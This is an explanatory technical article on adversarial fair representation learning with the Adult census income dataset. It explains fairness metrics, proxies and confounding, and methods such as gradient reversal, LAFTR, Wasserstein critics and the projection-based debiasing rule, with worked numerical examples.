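# Adversarial representation learning for fairness on the Adult income dataset, with confounded groups and the cost in accuracy

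## The Adult dataset, the fairness measures and what confounding means

Adversarial representation learning for fairness is a family of machine learning methods for making predictions about people without relying on a protected attribute, a group variable such as sex or race that should not affect a decision. One model learns to predict an outcome, such as whether a person has a high income. A second model, the adversary, is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's learned representation, and the first model is penalised more when the adversary is more accurate. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits Zemel and colleagues with first proposing to learn fair representations of people, and Edwards and Storkey with later connecting the idea to adversarial training.

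Researchers have tested these methods on many datasets, most often on Adult, a table of American workers. Below, X stands for a person's features, Y for the true income label (1 for high, 0 for low), A for the protected attribute and Ŷ for a model's prediction. When A is sex, A = 1 means a man and A = 0 a woman.

### The dataset

The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Barry Becker extracted the data, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. The repository's *Adult* (1996) page gives the source only as the 1994 census database, a description that could fit several Census Bureau products. It also lists the filters, which kept people over 16 with an income above $100 and at least some weekly working hours. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in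 *Retiring Adult*, matched the columns one at a time against survey variables and identified the source as a 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey, which reaches about 60,000 households a month.

Each row describes one person in fourteen columns. Age, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses are numbers. Education appears twice, as a named level and as a number from 1 to 16. Six more columns give the person's type of employer, occupation, country of origin, marital status, race and sex. The relationship column gives the person's place in the household as Husband, Wife, Own-child, Other-relative, Not-in-family or Unmarried. The remaining column, fnlwgt, is a weight that the Census Bureau computes to make its sample representative of the country. It is not a trait of the person, and fairness studies commonly drop it.

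The Adult dataset has 48,842 rows. The donors' notes, copied in the *uci census codebook*, give a random split into 32,561 rows for training and 16,281 for testing. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) counts 3,620 rows with a missing value, mostly in occupation and type of employer. Some researchers discard these rows, which leaves 30,162 for training and 15,060 for testing. Others keep them, and some don't report their choice, so accuracies from two papers may differ a little even without a fairness method.

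In the full table, 23.93% of people earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time. The donors' notes list error rates for sixteen standard algorithms of the 1990s, the best of which reached about 86% accuracy, and Ding and colleagues got 85% from an ordinary logistic regression. Using the columns therefore adds only about ten percentage points. A fairness method that lowers accuracy by two points loses about a fifth of that gain.

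The dataset has 32,650 men and 16,192 women, and the two groups differ much more in income than in number. The base rate of a group, P(Y=1 | A=a), is the share of the group that has the positive label. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) puts the women's base rate at 0.36 times the men's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.38. Given the overall base rate of 23.93%, this means that about 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have the positive label, or roughly 9,900 men and 1,770 women. The gap by race is smaller, with the base rate of non-white people at 0.60 times that of white people.

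These figures are so extreme largely because the $50,000 threshold is high. Median income in 1994 was $26,000, and Ding and colleagues place $50,000 at the 89th percentile of women's incomes, which is one of their reasons for wanting to replace the dataset. Models often do worse on disadvantaged groups, but their logistic regression was right for 92.7% of women and 85% of people overall. The threshold explains much of the high accuracy for women, since predicting a low income for every woman would already be right about 89% of the time. The threshold also leaves few high-earning women in the data. The standard test set should contain around 590, so an estimate of the share that a model correctly identifies has a sampling error of up to about four percentage points either way.

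### Why deleting the sex column is not enough

Besse and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, removing sex from the data before training, with logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting (a method that adds up many small decision trees). Accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the ratio between the shares of women and men the models predicted to be high earners. They had even removed the relationship column beforehand, as redundant with sex and marital status.

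Feng and colleagues found that deleting the sex column had a larger effect, though still a partial one. With all features available, their logistic regression assigned men an average probability of high income 2.39 times the average for women. Without the sex column, the ratio was 1.95. The ratio of the true base rates is about 2.8. Besse and colleagues compared the shares of people above a cut-off rather than average predicted probabilities, so the two results need not agree in size.

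Other columns account for the rest. Some are proxies, meaning features that reveal the protected attribute. The most direct one in Adult is the relationship column, where "Husband" means a man and "Wife" a woman. Weaker proxies add up too. Le Quy and colleagues found about seven times as many men as women working more than 40 hours a week, although the dataset has only twice as many men as women. Marital status, occupation and education each shift the odds that a person is a man or a woman a little further.

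The mechanism follows from the rules of probability. Let X be the features without sex. A model that ordinary training (minimising the average prediction error, with no fairness term) has fitted well approximates P(Y=1 | X), which breaks down as

P(Y=1 | X) = P(A=1 | X) · P(Y=1 | X, A=1) + P(A=0 | X) · P(Y=1 | X, A=0).

When the sex column is deleted, the prediction is an average of the men's rate and the women's rate, weighted by the probability of each sex given the other columns. Suppose that among people with a certain education and job, 40% of the men and 20% of the women have high incomes, and that the remaining columns help predict income only because they help predict sex. Someone who is 90% likely to be a man, given these columns, gets a prediction of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%, and someone who is 90% likely to be a woman gets 22%. The gap between these predictions is 16 points,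 compared with 20 points between the actual rates for men and women.

Besse and colleagues tried two other approaches, and neither worked. They cut the number of men to 16,192, so that the model was trained on as many women as men, but the disparities stayed about the same because balancing the numbers does not change the base rates. They also examined a test that French courts accept as evidence of discrimination, which changes only the sex on an application and checks whether the decision changes. The test detects nothing when models reconstruct sex from the other columns.

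Le Quy and colleagues warn that deleting all correlated features might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data, and in Adult it is hard to say which proxies to delete and where to stop. For example, the CDEI, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, used Adult in a worked example about marketing a credit card and treated weekly hours as a legitimate ground for distinguishing between people, but added that hours may themselves reflect pressure on women to stay at home and raise children. Whether a column is a legitimate ground or a proxy is partly a moral question, so correlations in the data cannot settle it.

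### Three measures of fairness

The experiments on Adult mostly use three measures to judge whether a method improves on column deletion. A small example can illustrate all three. It has ten men, four of whom are high earners, and ten women, two of whom are, so the base rates are 40% and 20%.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same share of positive predictions in each group:

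P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=0).

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. In a group of ten men and ten women, where four men and two women are high earners, a model might predict a high income for three men, all correctly, and for three women, including both high earners and one low earner. Both shares are 30%, so the gap is zero. The formula doesn't use the true labels, so choosing any three women would give the same result. A perfect model would select four men and two women, giving a gap of 20 points. On Adult, perfect prediction would leave a gap of about 19.5 points, the difference between the base rates. Some papers instead report the ratio of the two shares, called disparate impact. The customary legal threshold for this ratio in the United States is 0.8, and the ratio for the Adult labels is 0.36.

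Equal opportunity looks only at people who truly have the positive label and requires equal true positive rates, the true positive rate being the share of them whom the model finds:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0).

The model with three selections per group fails equal opportunity, since it selects three of the four high-earning men (75%) and both high-earning women (100%). A model that selects two of the four high-earning men and one of the two high-earning women passes, because both rates are 50%. If this second model also wrongly selects three of the six low-earning men and none of the low-earning women, it still passes, because errors about low earners do not affect equal opportunity. It then selects five men and one woman in total.

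Equalized odds closes that loophole by requiring equal false positive rates as well:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=0), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It allows the prediction to depend on the protected attribute only through the true label. The model that wrongly flags three of six low-earning men (50%) and none of eight low-earning women (0%) violates the criterion, but would satisfy it without those three mistakes.

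| Model | True positive rate, men / women | False positive rate, men / women | Share predicted high, men / women | Correct, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 4/4, 2/2 | 0/6, 0/8 | 4/10, 2/10 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 3/4, 2/2 | 0/6, 1/8 | 3/10, 3/10 | 18 |
| Half of the high earners found | 2/4, 1/2 | 0/6, 0/8 | 2/10, 1/10 | 17 |
| The same, with three low-earning men flagged | 2/4, 1/2 | 3/6, 0/8 | 5/10, 1/10 | 14 |

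Demographic parity and equalized odds pull apart whenever base rates differ. The share of a group that a model selects equals its true positive rate times the base rate, plus its false positive rate times the rest of the group. If both rates are the same for men and women, subtracting one group from the other gives

demographic parity gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates).

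The third model in the table has a gap of (0.5 − 0) × 20 = 10 points, which matches its row. Under equalized odds, the gap can vanish only if the base rates are equal or if the model flags low earners as often as high earners, which makes it useless. A method that drives both measures towards zero on Adult therefore also drives its predictions towards chance.

The choice of measure depends on what one thinks of the labels. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity where missing a deserving person is worse than favouring an undeserving one. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both treat the true label as correct, but in Adult the label records what people were actually paid, including any unfairness in their pay. Demographic parity does not rely on the true label, so it sometimes counts a correct prediction as a fault. Papers also summarize the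 equalized odds gap differently, so one has to check the convention before comparing their numbers. Le Quy and colleagues, for example, add the absolute differences in the two rates, which gives a figure between 0 and 2.

### Representation, encoder and adversary

Deleting a column leaves its proxies in the data, and deleting all of those as well removes too much information. Representation learning instead replaces all the columns. An encoder is a model that turns a person's features X into a vector of numbers, the representation Z, and a classifier predicts income from Z without seeing the original columns. A number in Z need not correspond to anything with a name, and might combine education, age and hours worked in whatever proportion helps to predict income.

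Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, describe the goal as a Z that contains as much information as possible about Y while filtering out information related to A. Each part is easy to achieve alone. An encoder that copies X into Z keeps all the information X contains about both income and sex. One that assigns everybody the same constant removes all information about sex but is useless for prediction. An encoder that fully achieves both parts may not exist when Y and A depend on each other, as they do in Adult.

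The adversary tests how much of A remains in Z by trying to predict the person's sex from Z, and the encoder learns to produce representations that make this prediction fail. If Z is statistically independent of A, then every prediction computed from Z alone is too, so demographic parity holds for any classifier later trained on Z, even one trained without regard to fairness. Equalized odds holds if Z and A are independent among high earners and, separately, among low earners. Both guarantees require actual independence, which is a stronger condition than one adversary's failure to predict A.

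### What "confounding" means

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two variables. In the Adult dataset, age confounds marriage and income. People in their forties are more likely than twenty-year-olds to be married and to earn a high income, so marriage and income would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Work on fair representations uses the word more loosely, for situations that call for different remedies.

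"Confounding" sometimes refers to proxies, meaning features that reveal a person's sex. The strict sense, a common cause of a feature and the label, also fits here to a degree, because sex helps determine whether the relationship column contains "Husband" or "Wife" and also affects pay. This confounding can exist without any flaw in the sample, and the link between "Husband" and being male will hold wherever someone applies the model.

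Elsewhere, "confounding" refers to the difference in base rates, meaning that sex and income are associated in the population. Strictly speaking, this is seldom confounding, because hardly anything in the table could cause a person's sex. The association arises through schooling, occupation, working hours and treatment by employers, which causal inference calls mediators. A model that uses this association will be right more often on new people from the same population, even if using it is objectionable.

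Confounding can also describe an association created by how the training sample was drawn. *DAGnosis* (2024), a paper on detecting inconsistencies in data, gives an example. Its training set contains men at both income levels but only high-earning women, while its test sets contain men and between 1,000 and 9,000 low-earning women. Being a woman therefore always goes with a high income in training, the reverse of the census pattern, and a model that learns this rule is wrong about every woman in the test sets. The association comes from selecting people by both sex and income rather than from a common cause of the two. This is called selection bias in causal inference. In Adult-Confounded, a variant made for fairness experiments, group correlations also reverse between training and testing.

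In these experiments, training data are confounded when group and label are so strongly associated that a model can use one in place of the other, but the association differs where the model is used. Confounding changes how hiding sex from the representation affects accuracy. If 30% of men and 11% of women truly have high incomes, equalising the predictions forces some errors, as the "equal shares" row of the table shows on a small scale. If the association exists only in the sample, hiding sex removes a shortcut that would have failed anyway, and accuracy may rise where the model is used. A researcher cannot tell these cases apart from the training table alone, because a real difference and a sampling accident can produce the same rows. The researcher must also know how the sample was drawn or have data from the place where the model will be used.

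## Training an encoder against an adversary that guesses sex

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers tried several ways of training an encoder against an adversary on Adult. The methods differ mostly in how they score the adversary and whose sex it has to guess.

### The objective

In the formulas below, f is the encoder, so Z = f(X), g is the classifier that predicts income from Z, and h is the adversary, which outputs a probability that the person is a man. Let L_Y be the average loss of the income predictions and L_A the average loss of the adversary's guesses. Both are usually cross-entropy losses, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. An adversary that gives 90% to a person's actual sex has a loss of 0.11 for that person. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. The training objective is

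min over f and g, max over h: L_Y − λ · L_A.

The adversary h affects only the second term, which has a minus sign, so maximising over h means minimising L_A. The encoder f affects both terms, and minimising over f means lowering the income loss while raising the adversary's loss. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training on the income loss alone.

Against a perfectly trained adversary, the encoder can raise L_A to at most 0.635. An adversary can achieve this average loss without using Z by giving everyone a 67% probability of being a man, which is the share of men in Adult. If Z led the adversary to do worse than this, further training would correct its guesses. L_A reaches 0.635 only if Z is independent of sex.

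Some versions add a decoder, a model that reconstructs X from Z, and include its error in the objective. This term keeps information in Z that predicting income alone would not require, which matters when someone else will use Z for another task. It also penalises an encoder that hides sex by giving everyone the same Z.

### One training step

All these models are neural networks, and training adjusts their weights in small steps. The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Moving each weight slightly against its gradient lowers the loss. One step of adversarial training runs as follows.

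1. Draw a small random batch of people from the training data.
2. Compute Z for each of them, then the income prediction and the adversary's guess.
3. Compute L_Y and L_A for the batch.
4. Adjust the classifier to lower L_Y and the adversary to lower L_A.
5. Adjust the encoder to lower L_Y − λ · L_A.

If θ stands for the encoder's weights and μ for the step size, the last instruction is

θ ← θ − μ · (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ · ∂L_A/∂θ).

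Suppose raising one of the encoder's weights would reduce both the classifier's loss L_Y and the adversary's loss L_A, with gradients of −0.3 and −0.2. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so training still raises the weight, but a third as fast as it would without an adversary. With λ = 2, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, so training lowers the weight, even though this makes the income predictions worse.

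During backpropagation, standard software adds gradients where two branches meet. The classifier and adversary branches meet at the encoder, so plain addition would train the encoder to help the adversary. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on its way back to the encoder. Backpropagation reaches the adversary's weights before this layer, so they receive the ordinary gradient and the adversary keeps improving. In an earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplies by −λ, which builds the adversary weight into the reversal. Steps 4 and 5 then become a single ordinary update of all the networks.

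Ganin and colleagues designed the layer for domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled data of one kind, such as computer-generated digits, and must work on unlabelled data of another kind, such as photographs of house numbers. Their adversary guesses which dataset an example came from. Fairness researchers kept the procedure but had the adversary guess the protected attribute instead. Researchers still use the layer, for example in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026).

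An untrained adversary gives the encoder mostly noise. For their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues therefore raised λ gradually from 0 to 1, using λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 at the halfway point. Another option is to update the adversary several times per encoder update. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) compared one, two, five and ten adversary updates on Adult, using a related method. The estimated information about sex in Z was 0.10, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.06, so the extra updates made only a modest difference.

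### The first comparison on Adult

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used all four networks: encoder, decoder, classifier and adversary. They put separate weights on the reconstruction, adversary and prediction terms, so the ratio of the adversary's weight to the prediction weight corresponds to λ. They updated the adversary on one batch and the other networks on the next, instead of using gradient reversal.

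Edwards and Storkey describe this procedure as a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence. The encoder's gradients become weak if the adversary is too accurate and uninformative if it is too inaccurate. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a limit such as 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a limit such as 60%.

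Their version of Adult had 102 attributes and 45,222 rows, after rows with missing values were dropped. They used about 35,000 rows for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. They compared their method with an earlier one by Zemel and colleagues, which represents each person by probabilities of belonging to a set of clusters and chooses the clusters so that they reveal little about sex.

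Edwards and Storkey trained each method with 100 random settings and picked the setting with the highest value of

accuracy − t × demographic parity gap

on the validation data. The number t states how many points of accuracy one point of the gap is worth, and they varied it from 0 to 3. They repeated the whole procedure on five random splits of the data. The adversarial method had the higher average score on the test data at every t, and for most values of t the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. They published these results as curves.

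They also plotted the demographic parity gap against the adversary's share of the combined adversary and prediction weights. The gap fell roughly linearly as this share rose, until further increases had little effect.

The comparison supports the adversarial method over one earlier method, which Edwards and Storkey found sensitive to its settings and prone to getting stuck in training. Five splits are few for a confidence interval. Edwards and Storkey also trained the classifier together with the encoder, so the experiment does not show how fair a classifier trained on Z afterwards would be.

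### Whose sex the adversary has to guess

The classifier and the adversary do not have to be trained on the same people. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) considered a company that knows the protected attribute of only a few users. They trained the classifier on the full training data and the adversary on a smaller set S, in which A is known. A gradient reversal layer connects the adversary to the encoder. The finished model does not need a person's sex to make a prediction.

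The income levels in S determine which fairness measure the encoder is trained to satisfy. If S contains only high earners, L_A depends only on how well the adversary distinguishes high-earning men from high-earning women, so it doesn't penalize differences between low-earning men and women. If the training succeeds completely, Z is independent of sex among high earners. Every prediction made from Z is then also independent of sex among high earners, which satisfies equal opportunity.

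| People in the adversary's data | Where Z becomes independent of sex | Resulting fairness measure |
|---|---|---|
| High earners only | Among high earners | Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) |
| Low earners only | Among low earners | Equal false positive rates |
| Both, in their real proportions | In the whole population | Demographic parity |

The last row depends on the proportions. Suppose S contains equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women. Income and sex are unrelated in this sample, so a representation containing only the true income label would not help the adversary guess sex. In the full Adult data, the same representation would satisfy equalized odds but not demographic parity, because the proportion of high earners differs between men and women. Beutel and colleagues link data from both income levels to demographic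 parity, but their mixed condition used equal numbers of high and low earners. Depending on how they combined this with balance by sex, it may have pushed the model closer to equalized odds.

The encoder was a single layer of 128 units. Results are averages over ten training runs of each variant, tested on 8,140 people. Each model's cut-off was set so that the overall share of positive predictions matched the training data, which prevents a model from shrinking the gaps just by predicting fewer high incomes. Without an adversary, accuracy was 82.33%, and the gaps were 19.1 points in demographic parity, 5.9 points in true positive rates and 10.8 points in false positive rates.

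With an adversary, the choice of examples had the predicted effects. High earners in S reduced the gap in true positive rates most, low earners reduced the gap in false positive rates most, and a mixture improved all the measures. The evidence on true positive rates is the weakest. A test set of 8,140 people should contain only about 295 high-earning women, so their true positive rate has a sampling error of up to about six points either way, as large as the gap the adversary was meant to close. Repeating the training ten times does not reduce this error if the test set stays the same.

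The balance between men and women in S mattered even more. With equal numbers of each, the adversary reduced all the gaps much further than with the natural proportions, and results varied less from run to run. This is probably because women make up only 15% of high earners in Adult. In a random sample of high earners, an adversary that always guesses "man" is right 85% of the time and gains little by using Z, so it passes little useful information back to the encoder.

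Beutel and colleagues trained the adversary on sets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 people. In most cases, even 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on the gaps. At 32 examples per step and 100,000 steps, each of the 500 appeared about 6,400 times. An adversary could memorise a set that small, but the gaps also narrowed on test data, so the encoder had learned something that applied to other people.

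Accuracy generally fell as the gaps narrowed. The balanced data improved fairness the most but also reduced accuracy the most. Beutel and colleagues show the effect of raising λ only in graphs, and add that finer tuning of λ found better compromises. Tuning is laborious because λ has no fixed relation to the size of the remaining gap. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* proposes letting the user set a limit on how much information about sex Z contains, and raising λ automatically during training while Z exceeds that limit.

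### A loss that bounds the demographic parity gap

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) consider a data owner who sells representations to a company that will train its own classifier. The company may not care about fairness, or may even want to discriminate, so the owner needs a guarantee that covers classifiers nobody has trained yet. Their method, LAFTR, provides one by changing how the adversary is scored.

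The score averages the adversary's results separately for men and women:

S_A(h) = (average of h among men) + (average of 1 − h among women) − 1.

If h outputs only 0 or 1, S_A is the share of men plus the share of women that h classifies correctly, minus 1. Perfect guessing scores 1. Calling everybody a man scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does guessing at random. Madras and colleagues call S_A a group-normalised loss because each group counts equally, whatever its size. The encoder minimises L_Y + λ · S_A, again with an optional reconstruction term.

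To see why the score bounds the demographic parity gap, take any classifier that somebody later trains on Z, and suppose it predicts a high income for 30% of men and 11% of women. An adversary could copy it by answering "man" whenever the classifier predicts a high income. This adversary recognises 30% of men and 89% of women, and scores 0.30 + 0.89 − 1 = 0.19, which is exactly the classifier's demographic parity gap. If a classifier favours women, the adversary gives the opposite answers and again scores the size of the gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as high as this copy, so

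demographic parity gap of any classifier on Z ≤ score of the best adversary on Z.

An encoder that holds the best adversary to a score of 0.05 therefore limits every later classifier to a gap of at most five points. For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues also give the adversary the true income label and average its results over four groups, one for each combination of sex and income. The best adversary's score then bounds the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. Their version of equal opportunity uses only the low earners, so it compares false positive rates, whereas most other papers compare true positive rates.

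Edwards and Storkey had already proved essentially the same bound for demographic parity, but they trained their adversary with cross-entropy, which does not measure the quantity in the bound. Madras and colleagues show the difference with a representation that is a single bit. In their example, 95 of every 100 people belong to group 0 and five to group 1. The bit is 1 for three of the 95 and for two of the five. The best adversary under cross-entropy gives a person whose bit is 1 a 40% probability of belonging to group 1. That is below one half, so it guesses group 0 for everybody and gets a group-normalised score of 0. An adversary trained on that score guesses group 1 when the bit is 1 and group 0 otherwise, and scores 92/95 + 2/5 − 1 = 0.37. The example somewhat overstates the problem, because the cross-entropy adversary still outputs different probabilities for the two values of the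 bit, and the encoder learns from those probabilities. The groups in Adult are also much closer in size, with two men for every woman.

The guarantee requires the best possible adversary, but the adversary in the Adult experiments had only one hidden layer of eight units. A stronger classifier could find differences that it misses. Madras and colleagues also acknowledge that their loss can be hard to optimise with gradients.

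Madras and colleagues tested the method as the data owner would use it. They trained the encoder with the adversary and then froze the encoder. On new data, they trained a classifier on Z with no fairness term and measured its accuracy and gaps on a test set. The encoder took sex as an input along with the other features, so, unlike the model of Beutel and colleagues, it can't be used without knowing each person's sex. They varied λ from 0.1 to 4 and took the median of seven runs at each value.

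The results are trade-off curves, one for each combination of adversary loss and fairness measure. Where the gaps were small, the encoder trained for a given measure was the most accurate on that measure. For demographic parity, it also did better than an encoder trained against a cross-entropy adversary. Its advantage was uneven elsewhere on the curves, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

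Numbers are available from a later comparison on Adult in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022), which ran LAFTR at two settings:

| Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap (sum of two differences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| LAFTR, λ = 0.1 | 84.2% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| LAFTR, λ = 0.5 | 84.0% | 0.12 | 0.07 |

LAFTR removed about two thirds of the equalized odds gap and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, which is about 6% of what the ordinary model gains over predicting a low income for everyone. The demographic parity gap fell by only about a third. It can stay high when the equalized odds gap is small because the share of high earners is 19.5 points higher among men than among women. A classifier that finds 60% of high earners and wrongly flags 8.5% of low earners is right 84% of the time. If both rates are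 the same for men and women, its demographic parity gap is still (0.60 − 0.085) × 19.5, or about ten points. The model at λ = 0.5 is close to this case. These results therefore show that the first reductions in the gaps lower accuracy only slightly, but we can't tell much from them about how much accuracy would be lost by removing the remaining 12 points of the demographic parity gap.

Adult has only one label to predict, so Madras and colleagues used medical insurance records to test whether a representation stays fair on new tasks. They trained an encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70, then trained classifiers on the representation Z to predict insurance claims for ten different conditions. LAFTR had the smallest equalized odds gap of the five methods on seven of the ten conditions, and its gap was on average about 20% smaller than that of a model trained on the original data. Zhang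 and colleagues developed a design at the same time in which the adversary sees only the classifier's prediction and the true label, but it brought no comparable improvement on the new tasks.

### Measuring the distance between the groups

Feng and colleagues tried the methods of Edwards and Storkey and of Madras and colleagues on Adult and found them unstable. Even when the adversary had failed to guess sex, a newly trained classifier of the same design could usually do so. Their own method measures how far apart the representations of men and women are, instead of guessing sex. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each group's representations are pictured as a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves.

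Calculating the distance directly takes too much computation. However, it equals, by a theorem, the largest difference between the groups' averages that any function of Z can produce, provided the function's output never changes by more than one unit per unit of change in Z. A network called the critic replaces the adversary and searches for this function. In each round, Feng and colleagues trained the critic until its result stopped changing, then updated the encoder and decoder once to lower the reconstruction loss plus a multiple of the distance. They did not use the income label to train the encoder.

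The Wasserstein distance also limits the gap in average scores between men and women. If a classifier's score changes by at most K per unit of distance in Z, that gap is at most K times the Wasserstein distance. This bound does not cover a yes-or-no decision that jumps at a cut-off.

In practice the critic was linear, which weakens the guarantee considerably because a linear function can detect only a difference between the groups' means. If Z were a single number, equal to 0 for every woman and to −1 or +1 for men in equal numbers, both groups would have a mean of 0 and a linear critic would find no distance between them. Yet a classifier that checked whether Z was 0 would identify everyone's sex.

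On Adult, the average squared error in reconstructing the features was 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an encoder and decoder trained without a critic and 1.12 for the method of Zemel and colleagues. Feng and colleagues also hid race, which has five categories in Adult. The highest average predicted probability of a high income for any racial group was 1.70 times the lowest with the original features and 1.01 times the lowest with the new representation. The F1 score, which combines the share of high earners found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.64 to 0.42. An encoder and decoder of the same design without a critic scored 0.53, so about half of the drop came from compressing the features.

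In another experiment, Feng and colleagues deliberately made the training labels unfair. They took 1,399 high-earning women who closely resembled high-earning men, roughly four fifths of all the high-earning women in Adult, and relabelled them as low earners. A linear classifier trained on the altered labels predicted a high income for 40.6% of these women when it used the original features and for 84.4% when it used the fair representation. Hiding sex can thus undo an association that exists only in the training labels, although the test favours the method because they chose women who resembled high-earning men.

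Unstable training remained the main practical complaint about adversaries. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried adversarial training on a Google product. It reduced the gap in false positive rates but was sometimes hard to train reliably. They proposed a simpler penalty on the correlation between predictions and group membership. This penalty also reduced the gap, and training was more stable. *FairITR* (2026), on rules for choosing individuals' treatments, keeps the adversary and adds a similar penalty as a safeguard. Like the linear critic, that penalty compares only the groups' means.

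## An adversary that sees only the prediction

A bank that trains one classifier for its own use, instead of selling representations to others, needs only that classifier's predictions to be fair. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) proposed a design that suits this case. It has no separate encoder, and the adversary receives the classifier's output Ŷ instead of a representation Z.

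Ŷ here is the predicted probability of a high income rather than a yes-or-no decision, because gradients cannot pass through a decision that jumps at a cut-off. The adversary receives only Ŷ for demographic parity, and both Ŷ and the true label Y for equalized odds. In the Adult test set, 85% of high earners and 61% of low earners are men, so Y already helps the adversary predict sex, whatever the classifier outputs. The classifier is penalized only for the information about sex that Ŷ adds to Y. For equal opportunity, Zhang and colleagues follow Beutel and colleagues in training the adversary on high earners only.

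An adversary that reads only one or two numbers has a much easier task than one that reads a whole vector, so even a very small adversary can come close to the best possible guess. But the method protects only the output. The classifier's inner layers may still contain a great deal of information about sex, which a new classifier trained on them could use.

### A model that cancels a proxy

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. Each person belongs to group A = 0 or A = 1 with equal probability and has a hidden quantity v, which could stand for earning power. The mean of v is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The model receives A and a feature u, which is v plus random noise. The label Y is 1 if a second noisy reading of v is above zero.

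Ordinary logistic regression on these data learns roughly

Ŷ = σ(0.7u + 0.7A),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any number into a probability. The two weights are equal because the best estimate of v, given both inputs, is the average of u and A. Deleting A would not make the model fair, since u is a proxy that is one unit higher on average in group 1. Trained against an adversary that reads only Ŷ, the model becomes roughly

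Ŷ = σ(0.6u − 0.6A + 0.6).

The weight on A is now negative and exactly cancels the group difference in u. The quantity u − A varies around 0 with the same spread in both groups, so the predictions satisfy demographic parity. For a person from group 1 with u = 1.5 and one from group 0 with u = 0.5, each half a unit above their group's average, the ordinary model predicts 85% and 59%, and the adversarial model predicts 71% for both.

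This solution uses group membership explicitly. A person with u = 1 receives a prediction of 65% in group 1 and 77% in group 0. The model also needs A as an input whenever it makes a prediction. Without A, it could achieve parity in this example only by ignoring u and giving everyone the same prediction.

### The projection term

The training rule differs from the one in the previous section, where the main model moved against the gradient of L_Y − λ · L_A. If W stands for the classifier's weights, Zhang and colleagues move W against

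∇L_Y − proj(∇L_Y onto ∇L_A) − λ · ∇L_A,

where both gradients are taken with respect to W, and λ is the adversary weight, which they write as α. The middle term is new. It is the part of the prediction gradient that points along the adversary's gradient, and the rule subtracts it.

Suppose the classifier has two weights, with ∇L_Y = (−0.3, −0.4) and ∇L_A = (−0.2, 0). Raising either weight would improve the income predictions, but raising the first would also lower the adversary's loss. With λ = 1, the rule without a projection gives (−0.3 + 0.2, −0.4) = (−0.1, −0.4), so training raises both weights and the adversary's loss falls. The projection of ∇L_Y onto ∇L_A is (−0.3, 0). Subtracting it from ∇L_Y leaves (0, −0.4), and subtracting λ∇L_A then gives (0.2, −0.4). Training now lowers the first weight, which raises the adversary's loss, and still raises the second, which improves the predictions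 without affecting the adversary.

For small enough steps, the projected rule never lowers the adversary's loss at its current settings, whatever the value of λ. The last term is still necessary because without it, no part of the update would be designed to raise that loss. Since each step uses only a random batch of people, the classifier would then probably drift towards lowering it.

The projection also changes what λ means. Under the ordinary rule, training can settle where a small gain in accuracy exactly balances a small loss in fairness, and λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. The projected rule can't settle at such a point, because it keeps changing the weights to raise the adversary's loss as long as a small change could still raise it. Training therefore stops at a compromise only because the steps become very small.

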